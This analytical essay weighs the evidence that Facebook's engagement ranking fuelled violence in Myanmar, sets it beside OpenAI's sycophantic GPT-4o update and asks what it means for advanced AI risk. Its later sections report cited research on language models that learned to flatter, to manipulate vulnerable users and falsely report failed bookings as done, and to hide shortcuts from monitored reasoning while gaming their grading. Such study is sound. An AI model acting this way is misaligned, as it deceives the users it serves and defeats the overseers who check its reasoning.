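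Facebook said it did not want hatred on its platform, but its ranking probably increased people's exposure to it in Myanmar, which fits the definition of misspecification. Nobody has shown that there would have been fewer killings if the ranking had optimized for a different target, so the atrocities themselves are not an established case.

### Four diagnoses

People who agree that Facebook did harm in Myanmar can disagree about what went wrong:

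| Diagnosis | What went wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proxy | Engagement was a poor measure of what Facebook wanted | A different ranking target would have reduced the harm |
| Neglect | Too few people reviewed posts in local languages | More local moderators would have reduced the harm |
| State misuse | An army used the platform for its own campaign | Neither change would have been enough |
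| Self-serving target | Engagement served the company while others bore the cost | The company would keep the target even if it knew of the harm |

The diagnoses of a bad proxy, neglect and state misuse can all be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hateful posts led 100 civilians in one district to join the army's attacks. A better ranking target would have cut that number by 20%, to 80, and enough Burmese-speaking moderators would have halved it, to 50. Both changes together would have cut it to 40. The bad proxy and neglect diagnoses would then both be correct, and so would state misuse, because the soldiers would still have burned the villages even with both changes.

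The example also shows why the blame can't be divided into separate shares that add up to the total. Facebook prevents 20 people from joining if it makes only the first change and 50 if it makes only the second, but only 60 if it makes both, because some people would have stayed home after either change.

Experiments on ranking could test the bad-proxy diagnosis, which implies that a different target would have done less harm. But they could not show whether engagement was a poor measure of what the company wanted or an accurate measure of a self-serving goal, because both explanations imply the same result. Only evidence about the company's decisions can settle that.

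Zuckerberg did not want to extend the downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions) change if it significantly reduced engagement, but Facebook did stop counting angry reactions, which did not reduce activity. Both decisions are consistent with a company that fixes harms when doing so has little effect on engagement. But Facebook made them years after the 2017 expulsions from Myanmar, and no published document shows that its leaders knew before the expulsions that the ranking was contributing to violence there.

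To test the effect of neglecting moderation, researchers would need places or periods in which moderation changed but ranking did not. Germany's law on hateful posts comes closest, and its estimated effect on attacks was small. State misuse is easier to assess because researchers can compare countries. Facebook ranked posts by similar rules in much of the world and moderated many languages poorly, yet mass expulsions were rare. Ranking and neglect were therefore not enough to cause one, though they may have made this expulsion worse.

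The evidence from Myanmar is strongest for state misuse of the platforms, given the army's planning and covert propaganda. Neglect by the platforms is also well documented, though its effect on the violence is uncertain. In a November 2026 statement, the Myanmar Internet Project blamed both military-linked networks and platform failures. It accused platforms of amplifying harmful narratives, but it asked for better moderation in local languages, action against repeat offenders and more transparency about enforcement, and did not ask platforms to change what their recommenders optimize for.

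### Ranking by approval across groups

One proposed replacement for engagement ranking is bridging-based ranking, which Ovadya and Thorburn describe as a way to reward posts that increase understanding and trust between divided groups. It usually means promoting posts that people who normally disagree with each other approve of.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains a simple version called max-min agreement, which scores each item by its lowest approval rate in any group. In a town that is 90% Buddhist and 10% Muslim, half the Buddhists and none of the Muslims might approve of a rumour about Muslims, while 30% of each group approve of a post about flood repairs. Ranking by total approval puts the rumour first, by 45% to 30%. Max-min agreement scores the rumour zero and puts the flood repair post first.

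The project used this method, and the one behind X's Community Notes, with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. X publishes these user-written notes on posts only if people on both sides of politics rate them as helpful. Peacebuilders are already looking for agreement, so their dialogue is weak evidence of how the method would work among people who hate each other. The method also needs members of each group to take part. In Myanmar, a Rohingya village with few accounts would have had little influence, and the army could have used fake accounts to supply the missing approval.

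Stray and colleagues used this idea in "Diverse Approval", one of the five alternative feeds in their American trial. A language model predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable and engaging the average Republican and the average Democrat would find each post. The software replaced political and social posts with ones that scored at least 3 for both parties. The scores were predictions rather than real votes, and the researchers did not systematically check them.

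The Diverse Approval feed did not significantly reduce polarisation by itself, and people who had it spent less time on X. Across all five feeds, however, people spent an average of 0.32 minutes a day more on X, 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit. A less divisive feed therefore need not greatly reduce the time people spend on a platform. If a company rejects such a feed even when it would lose nothing by adopting it, habit or doubt about the benefits is a better explanation than a self-serving target.

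The trial also tested quality as a target. Only two feeds reduced polarisation by themselves. One added credible news, but this didn't improve people's knowledge of the news, and participants reported worse experiences on the platforms. The other promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones, and it didn't significantly worsen participants' reported experience.

### Ranking by what people say they want

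Platforms have made more use of stated preferences, because satisfied users tend to come back. Meta trained a model on its Reels survey to predict whether a video would match a user's interests, then added the prediction to its ranking formula. In a test on more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's rules fell by 0.34%.

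This is good evidence that the old target was a flawed measure of users' interests. But it does little to show whether the target was a bad proxy for those interests or a self-serving choice, because a company would adopt a change that increased engagement in either case. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) similarly reports that both satisfaction and watch time rose in a week-long test on a short-video platform.

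A newer Meta system lets people describe what they want in words. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, explain that a language model scores how well each post fits a user's requests. The software then blends this score with predicted engagement:

final score = α · (fit with requests) + (1 − α) · (predicted engagement)

The company chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. The requests have no effect on the feed when α is 0, and engagement has no effect when it is 1. The software also removes posts that clash badly with what the user has asked for.

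In a months-long test on adults in the United States and Canada, users disliked 2.74% fewer posts and dismissed 1.70% fewer. A version with the new feedback buttons but without the new ranking did not significantly reduce either, so the improvement came from the ranking. But people who never use the controls mostly get the ordinary feed, and someone who enjoys hateful posts has no reason to ask for fewer.

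People do not always prefer the feed they asked for. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes 48% of the time, preferred the baseline feed 29% of the time, and had no preference 23% of the time. A feed that follows people's wishes may also show them attacks on another group if that is what they want, as Milli and colleagues found with American political tweets.

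None of these trials measured violence. The closest outcome was the American participants' support for political violence, which didn't change. Meta's 0.34% fall in violations covers every kind of rule-breaking, so it doesn't show whether incitement fell. The trials show that platforms can change their objectives at a modest cost, and sometimes at a profit, but not that doing so would prevent an attack.

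### Moderation in Myanmar since 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would allow "more speech" and make fewer mistaken removals, with its automated systems concentrating on illegal and severe violations. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) compares the company's worldwide figures from before and after the change:

| Facebook deletions | Second half of 2024 | Second half of 2025 | Change |
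|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | 11.5 million | 1.4 million | −88% |
| Hateful conduct | 12.2 million | 2.5 million | −80% |

Nearly all of the fall in deletions was in posts that Facebook found before anyone reported them. For violence and incitement, deletions of such posts fell from about 11.3 million to about 1 million, and their share of all deletions fell from 98% to between 71% and 81%. Some of the earlier deletions were probably mistakes, so the figures do not show how much more hateful material stayed up.

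From August 2025 to July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar found 612 posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok that it judged hateful enough that international law allows or requires restricting them. It then tested how Facebook responded to the 232 posts that were on Facebook, 57% of which targeted the Rohingya.

Within a month, 132 of the 232 posts (57%) had disappeared without the group's intervention. The group reported the other 100 through ordinary accounts, and Facebook removed three. Facebook removed 13 more after appeals, leaving 84 posts, or 36% of the original set, online. It rejected most of the reports after exactly 96 or 120 hours. The group suspects that software may have closed some of them at a deadline, but it could not confirm this.

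These results are not comparable with the leaked estimate that Facebook once removed less than 5% of hate speech, although they look much better. That estimate covered hate speech across the platform. Human Rights Myanmar found its posts through searches, recommendations and tips, and could not tell whether Facebook or the users who posted them had deleted the ones that disappeared. It also reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the count. Without a similar survey from before 2025, we can't tell whether Meta's new policy made moderation in Myanmar worse.

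Human Rights Myanmar's monitoring showed that reporting a hateful post achieved little once the post had stayed up for a month. This supports the view that neglect continues, but the group did not find a causal link between the posts and violence. It also tried to measure amplification but gave up because the platforms released too little data. New accounts that searched for related material soon received recommendations for discriminatory posts, but the group had no differently ranked feed for comparison.

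Researchers could use Meta's change to test the neglect diagnosis if the company published, for each country, how many hateful posts it deleted and how often such posts were viewed. They could then check whether exposure rose most where Meta had relied most on automatic detection, and whether attacks followed.

### OpenAI's flattering chatbot

The link between a badly chosen objective and its result is much better documented for GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI used in its chatbot ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

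OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, software scores the model's answers on several measures, called reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

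Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and people who tried the update liked it. According to a New York Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but others overruled it after tests showed that users kept coming back.

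The evidence is much stronger than the evidence about Facebook's ranking in Myanmar:

| | Facebook's ranking in Myanmar | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Change of target | More weight on reactions from 2017, worldwide | New reward from user ratings, with other changes |
| Comparison | No published comparison of feeds | The model before and after the update |
| Outcome | Killings by soldiers and civilians | The model's own answers |
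| Reversal | None during the violence | Old version restored within days |

The outcome matters most here because training directly shapes what a chatbot writes, while a feed can contribute to a killing only through several further steps.

However, OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and published no test that removed only the user-rating signal. Restoring the old version reversed every change at once. The evidence that the update caused the extra flattery is therefore very strong, but the claim that user ratings were an important part of the cause rests mainly on the company's judgement.

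New research also counts against the broader idea that chatbots flatter people because they are trained on people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But the models were small, and their training did not include live ratings from ChatGPT's users. The finding makes user ratings a less likely source of sycophancy in general, but it is compatible with OpenAI's claim that a new signal made an existing tendency worse.

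Evidence about serious harm to users is weaker still. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reported hospitalisations and deaths among people who had troubling conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive had begun receiving emails about users who felt uniquely understood by the chatbot by March 2025, before the update, so the new reward signal cannot explain all the cases. An investigator would need the same kind of evidence to show that flattery caused a particular death as to show that a Facebook post caused a particular killing.

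Several of the diagnoses fit this case too. User ratings were a bad proxy for good answers, and failing to test for sycophancy was a form of neglect. OpenAI launched the update because users liked the model and came back, which suggests a self-serving target, but it withdrew the update within days of seeing its effects. Some users did not want a less agreeable chatbot. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o every day shortly before its planned retirement in February 2026, and some of them protested.

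The update flattered OpenAI's own customers, who could see the problem in their conversations, so the company's quick reversal does not show that it would have acted as quickly to protect outsiders. Most people in Myanmar were not on Facebook in 2017, and those who suffered most from hatred there had far less power than OpenAI's customers to make Facebook change its platform.

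## Arguments from recommenders to advanced AI

Several prominent writers cite social media as an early warning about AI. They reason that if simple software with a badly chosen target did so much damage, far more capable software with the same flaw could do much worse. They disagree about what the simple software did, and not all of them rely on Myanmar.

### Russell, Harari and the Center for Humane Technology

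In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that software designed to maximise clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to show people what they already like. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so on his account the software learns to make people more extreme. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences and asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. An online post by zdgroff, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), quotes the passage at length and does not mention Myanmar.

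Myanmar is central to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument in *Nexus* (2024). In an extract in The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, Harari objects that when Facebook admitted it had not done enough to stop people misusing the platform, it left out what its own algorithms did. He compares the algorithms to newspaper editors rather than printing presses, and writes that in 2016 and 2017 they "were making active and fateful decisions by themselves". His example is a contest for attention between Wirathu, a Buddhist monk who spread hatred of Muslims, and Vithuddha, a Buddhist abbot who sheltered more than 800 Muslims in his monastery and told the mob outside that it would have to kill him too. Harari writes that the algorithms were the "kingmakers" and that they chose Wirathu's side.

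In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari extends the lesson of recommenders to later AI systems. He calls the feed algorithms "extremely primitive", likens today's AI to an amoeba, and expects the equivalent of a T. rex by 2040 or 2050.

The phrase "first contact" comes from *The AI Dilemma* (2023), a talk by the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit organisation. The talk's summary describes social media as humanity's first contact with AI, "and humanity lost", and large language models as the second. Tristan Harris, who gave the talk with Aza Raskin, later described the AI behind social media as a "narrow misaligned AI that went rogue" in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post. "Misaligned" means that it pursued something other than what people wanted.

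Harari and Raskin, who often appear as allies, explain the damage differently. Harari told his interviewer that the algorithms did something "unexpected and unanticipated because they are AI". When the two shared a stage in October 2024, Raskin called the results "foreseeable outcomes from a business model", according to the transcript in the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*. If Raskin is right, the main remedy is to change what companies earn money from. That might not be enough if Harari is right, because even a company with excellent incentives could be surprised by its own software.

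### The argument in four steps

Stripped of its examples, the argument that these writers share runs as follows:

1. A simple system with a crude target caused mass harm.
2. The crude target was the cause of that harm.
3. Stronger systems pursue their targets more effectively.
4. So stronger systems with crude targets will cause greater harm.

Whether a simple system caused mass harm depends on the kind of harm. In several American audits and experiments, engagement ranking showed people more hostile posts than a chronological feed did, on platforms with hundreds of millions of users. But nobody has shown that engagement ranking caused the killing of Rohingya in 2017.

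The available evidence is not enough to support Harari's version. He writes that the algorithms recommended Wirathu's posts to hundreds of thousands of people in 2016 and 2017. The best published figure on how Facebook's software spread Wirathu's material covers a single video in 2020, and his many followers could have seen his posts even in a newest-first feed. Showing that the algorithms determined which monks became influential would require knowing how many people saw each monk's posts and how many would have seen them under another ranking.

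The claim that the target was the cause is weaker still, because there were many other possible causes. Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part IV*, lists a hopeless moderation effort, payments to publishers and a tolerated covert influence operation alongside the recommendation algorithms. The four diagnoses of bad proxy, neglect, state misuse and self-serving target are mostly compatible. Carrigan (2023), in *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, similarly complains that Harris and Raskin discuss a race between companies without discussing the political economy of the technology industry. On that view, the focus on engagement was a symptom of commercial pressure, and a company under the same pressure might have done similar damage with a different metric.

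In his conversation with Raskin, Harari argued that people give local explanations for the breakdown of political debate in the United States, but the same thing has happened in Israel, France and Brazil, so the cause must be the technology these countries share. They also share other things, such as smartphones and a weakened press. The same reasoning counts against blaming the feed for the atrocities in Myanmar, because Facebook used similar ranking rules in many countries where no army expelled a minority.

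The premise that stronger systems pursue their targets more effectively can be supported without evidence from Myanmar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one post in 1,000 is an incendiary rumour and that any such rumour would get a higher engagement score than every other post. Software that picks the highest-scoring of ten random posts will show a rumour about 1% of the time. If the target stays the same but the search improves to cover 1,000 posts, the software will show one about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

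But if the highest-scoring post in 1,000 were a wedding photo, the stronger search would displace the rumours. Better optimization makes a crude target more dangerous only when harmful options are among the highest-scoring. Designers often don't know whether they are, which is a good reason to worry, but this has to be checked for each target.

Greater capability can also improve the safeguards. In 2017 Facebook's software was poor at recognising hate speech in Burmese. A model that read Burmese well could have helped the moderation system catch provocative posts, but it could also have helped the ranking system find them. Which effect would have been larger depends on what the company used the model for.

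The conclusion therefore also assumes that targets stay crude, that harmful options score well on them, that safeguards don't keep up, and that people give the systems enough power for mistakes to matter. If all this holds, it follows that advanced AI can cause greater harm, but not that it will. Myanmar would not justify the stronger claim either, since one disaster can't establish a general rule about systems that work quite differently.

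### Whether software learns to change its users

Russell's mechanism would make feeds a much closer parallel to advanced AI, because software that changes people so that it scores better later does more than predict their clicks.

In this invented example, recommender software gains by changing the user only if it maximises clicks over several days. The user sees one post a day and clicks on 10% of ordinary news posts. The user clicks on only 8% of conspiracy posts at first, but on 15% after five days of seeing them. Software that maximises the chance of a click today will show news every day and will average 1.0 clicks over ten days. Software that maximises the ten-day total will show conspiracy posts from the start, because it will then average 5 × 0.08 + 5 × 0.15 = 1.15 clicks.

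What Facebook has published about its 2017 ranking formula includes no term for how a post would change the user. The feed could still have changed people as a side effect of showing them what they already reacted to, but that is not what Russell describes.

zdgroff doubted that Russell's mechanism operates in current systems. Making people more predictable is hard, and any gain would be tiny beside the gain from simply showing them what they like today. A commenter added that people click on extreme political content anyway, so software would promote it even if it had no effect on their views. In the example above, if the user clicked on 12% of conspiracy posts from the beginning, both kinds of software would show them, and nobody could tell the two apart by looking at the feed.

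Another commenter replied that it doesn't matter whether software "intends" to radicalise anyone. Training keeps whatever scores well, so it can produce software that changes users if doing so scores well. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) stud ​ies how this could happen, using a simple game in which one action gives more reward now but lowers the next reward. A system trained only on its immediate reward should always choose that action. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained several copies at once and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Some of the resulting systems began to give up immediate reward for higher reward later, although their own training target hadn't changed.

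In a toy recommender with simulated users whose interests drifted, systems with a strong outer loop also did better by shifting the users. In the simple game, the problem went away when the researchers kept moving the copies between environments, so that no copy inherited the conditions it had created.

Social media companies have an outer loop too. Engineers test versions of a feed on different users and keep the ones that do best, sometimes based on measures of effects weeks ahead. If a version did well because it had made its users more extreme, the company could adopt it without any person or program planning that effect. This is the most plausible way for Russell's mechanism to arise in a feed that only predicts today's clicks, but there is no published evidence that it happened at Facebook.

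Some systems are designed to look ahead. A commenter in the same discussion cited Facebook's experiments with using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send, but could not tell how far ahead the software planned. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to increase a running total of rewards. Stray and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommender designs struggled with long-term outcomes, even where a business depended on keeping subscribers for years. This suggests that most feeds of the time were not capable of deliberate long-range manipulation.

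Russell later studied the mechanism with Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences changed with what they saw. Recommenders that optimized for long-term engagement had an incentive to move users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The researchers then estimated how each user's preferences would have changed without interference from the recommender, and penalized recommenders for shifting them too far from that path. The penalized recommenders manipulated users less and still kept them engaged.

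All of this supports the weaker half of Russell's claim, that the incentive exists and training can lead a recommender to act on it. It is unknown whether a real feed has ever made people more extreme in order to predict them better. zdgroff proposed giving some people a recommender and others none, then putting both groups in the same environment to see whether the first group has become easier to predict. This would help, but a positive result would still leave open whether the software had benefited from the change or only caused it.

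The mechanism also creates a difficulty for Russell's proposed solution. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) sets out his three principles for safe machines: a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. But a machine that can alter behaviour could satisfy people's preferences by giving them preferences that are easy to satisfy. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) starts from Russell's passage on recommenders and makes the underlying point that a learning system is often not neutral towards the preferences it learns. Carroll and his co-authors' penalty is one attempt to fix this, though someone still has to decide which changes in a person count as natural.

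### Language models that game their targets

A chatbot writes its own material instead of choosing among other people's posts, so researchers can directly observe what it has learned from its training target. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained fairly small language models to win approval from simulated users. The models, which played roles such as a therapist and a booking assistant, reliably learned extreme tactics. The booking assistant, for example, learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded.

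In one version, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate these users while behaving properly towards everyone else. This is very hard to catch, because an inspector who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰). Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others.

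The researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward manipulation, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward it. It does show that training a model for approval can teach it to treat a few people very badly while the average user notices nothing wrong. OpenAI's trouble with a flattering version of GPT-4o suggests that the problem also occurs outside simulations, although that update changed several things at once.

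The most capable AI models also game their targets. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but the model partly learned not to write about them. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

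This is better evidence that capable systems exploit crude targets than anything from Myanmar. The result appeared in the model's own behaviour, with no publishers, mobs or generals acting between the target and the outcome, and it would hold even if Facebook's ranking had no effect on violence. It is not evidence of mass harm, because it comes from a training run. According to the same document, Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests Google built to tempt it to do so.

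### What Facebook's history can teach about AI

People who cite Facebook as a warning may mean that optimizing crude measures can do harm at scale, that institutions can ignore warnings, or that AI systems may pursue goals against their makers' wishes. People can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for another.

The research on recommenders is directly relevant to the argument that optimizing for crude measures causes harm, and it moderately supports that argument. Ranking for engagement increased exposure to hostile posts in several feeds, but the measured effects on people's feelings are small, and no one has measured the effects on violence.

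Facebook's history is most useful as a lesson about institutions. The company neglected moderation in Myanmar after years of warnings, which would be damning even if its ranking of posts had made no difference to the violence.

Raskin also said in 2024 that Facebook could remove the reshare button once a post had been passed on twice, and that this would reduce misinformation and hate speech more than the tens of billions of dollars it was spending on moderation. He said the company refused because the change "hurt engagement a little bit". Facebook's 2019 experiment with limits on reshares supports part of his account. But Raskin gave no measurements for the comparison with moderation, and the company did more than he implied, since it had demoted distant reshares in at least two countries.

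The recommender evidence is almost no help in judging whether AI will work against its makers. Facebook's engineers could change the feed's weights whenever they liked, although Harris's phrase "went rogue" suggests software that had escaped its owners' control. When they stopped counting angry reactions, the feed followed the new formula, and the software did nothing to restore the old one. The obstacle to earlier changes was the company's reluctance to lose engagement. Evidence on whether AI will resist correction has to come from studying systems capable of resisting, as in Google's tests for sabotage.

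Harari's word "decisions" blurs this distinction. It is fair if it means that nobody at Facebook picked the individual posts, but misleading if it suggests that the software had aims of its own.

### People, institutions and weak examples

The most obvious objection to Harari is that people wrote the hateful posts and people did the killing. He has a good reply to the first part. In the Center for Humane Technology conversation, he said that companies should be liable for what their algorithms do, not for what their users write. If software picks a hateful conspiracy theory over a biology lesson from the enormous amount people publish, the company is responsible for that choice, just as an editor who prints someone else's call for murder on the front page shares the blame with its author.

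This settles who is responsible for how the feed was ranked, but not what the ranking caused. Soldiers in Rakhine acted under orders, and any death the feed contributed to also required people who could have refused to take part. Future AI might not need such people. An AI agent that can move money or operate machinery could do damage directly, so there would be fewer human checks on the effects of a crude optimization target than there were at Facebook. Myanmar may understate the danger in that respect, but only because it is a different kind of case.

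Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical that giving AI crude targets would lead to catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that a system would have to perform well in less important jobs before anyone gave it control over consequential decisions. A system that followed instructions too literally, or lacked common sense, would fail in those earlier jobs. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss, and trust ordinary safeguards and institutions more than efforts to perfect the models.

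Facebook's history partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the worst failures there were institutional, but it also exposes a weakness in their argument. The tests that mattered most to the company measured engagement, which was also the feed's target, so the feed passed them. A trial reveals a bad target only if someone measures the harm it does, including harm to people who don't use the product. Google's accident raises another difficulty, because a model that has learned not to mention its shortcuts will look better in a test that relies on reading its reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that Google did catch the problem.

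Other critics worry that a doubtful example will discredit a sound argument. The claim about Myanmar tends to get stronger as people repeat it. Harari wrote that algorithms promoted hatred and helped decide which monk people heard. Tasmanian Times' *'Nexus', by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of his book, states that "it was the algorithm – dumb AI – that caused the slaughter", and attributes the killing and expulsion to Myanmar's citizens without mentioning the army. A reader who then learns that generals planned the campaign may conclude that the whole case about AI is equally careless. The blog I'd Rather Be Writing asked its book club whether Harari was cherry-picking Myanmar to support a general claim about misaligned AI.

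The usual defence is that the argument doesn't depend on the illustration. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses feeds that maximise time on a platform, and end up selecting enraging content, as one of several examples of systems exploiting a flawed measure. Another is a healthcare algorithm that used spending on patients as a stand-in for how ill they were. Stray and colleagues likewise treat the choice of an objective as a well-known difficulty across AI, and ask what recommenders should optimize for if not engagement. If Facebook's ranking turned out to have had no effect on the violence in Myanmar, neither argument would be weaker, but Harari's would lose its main example, because he offers Myanmar as proof that algorithms have already made decisions with terrible consequences.
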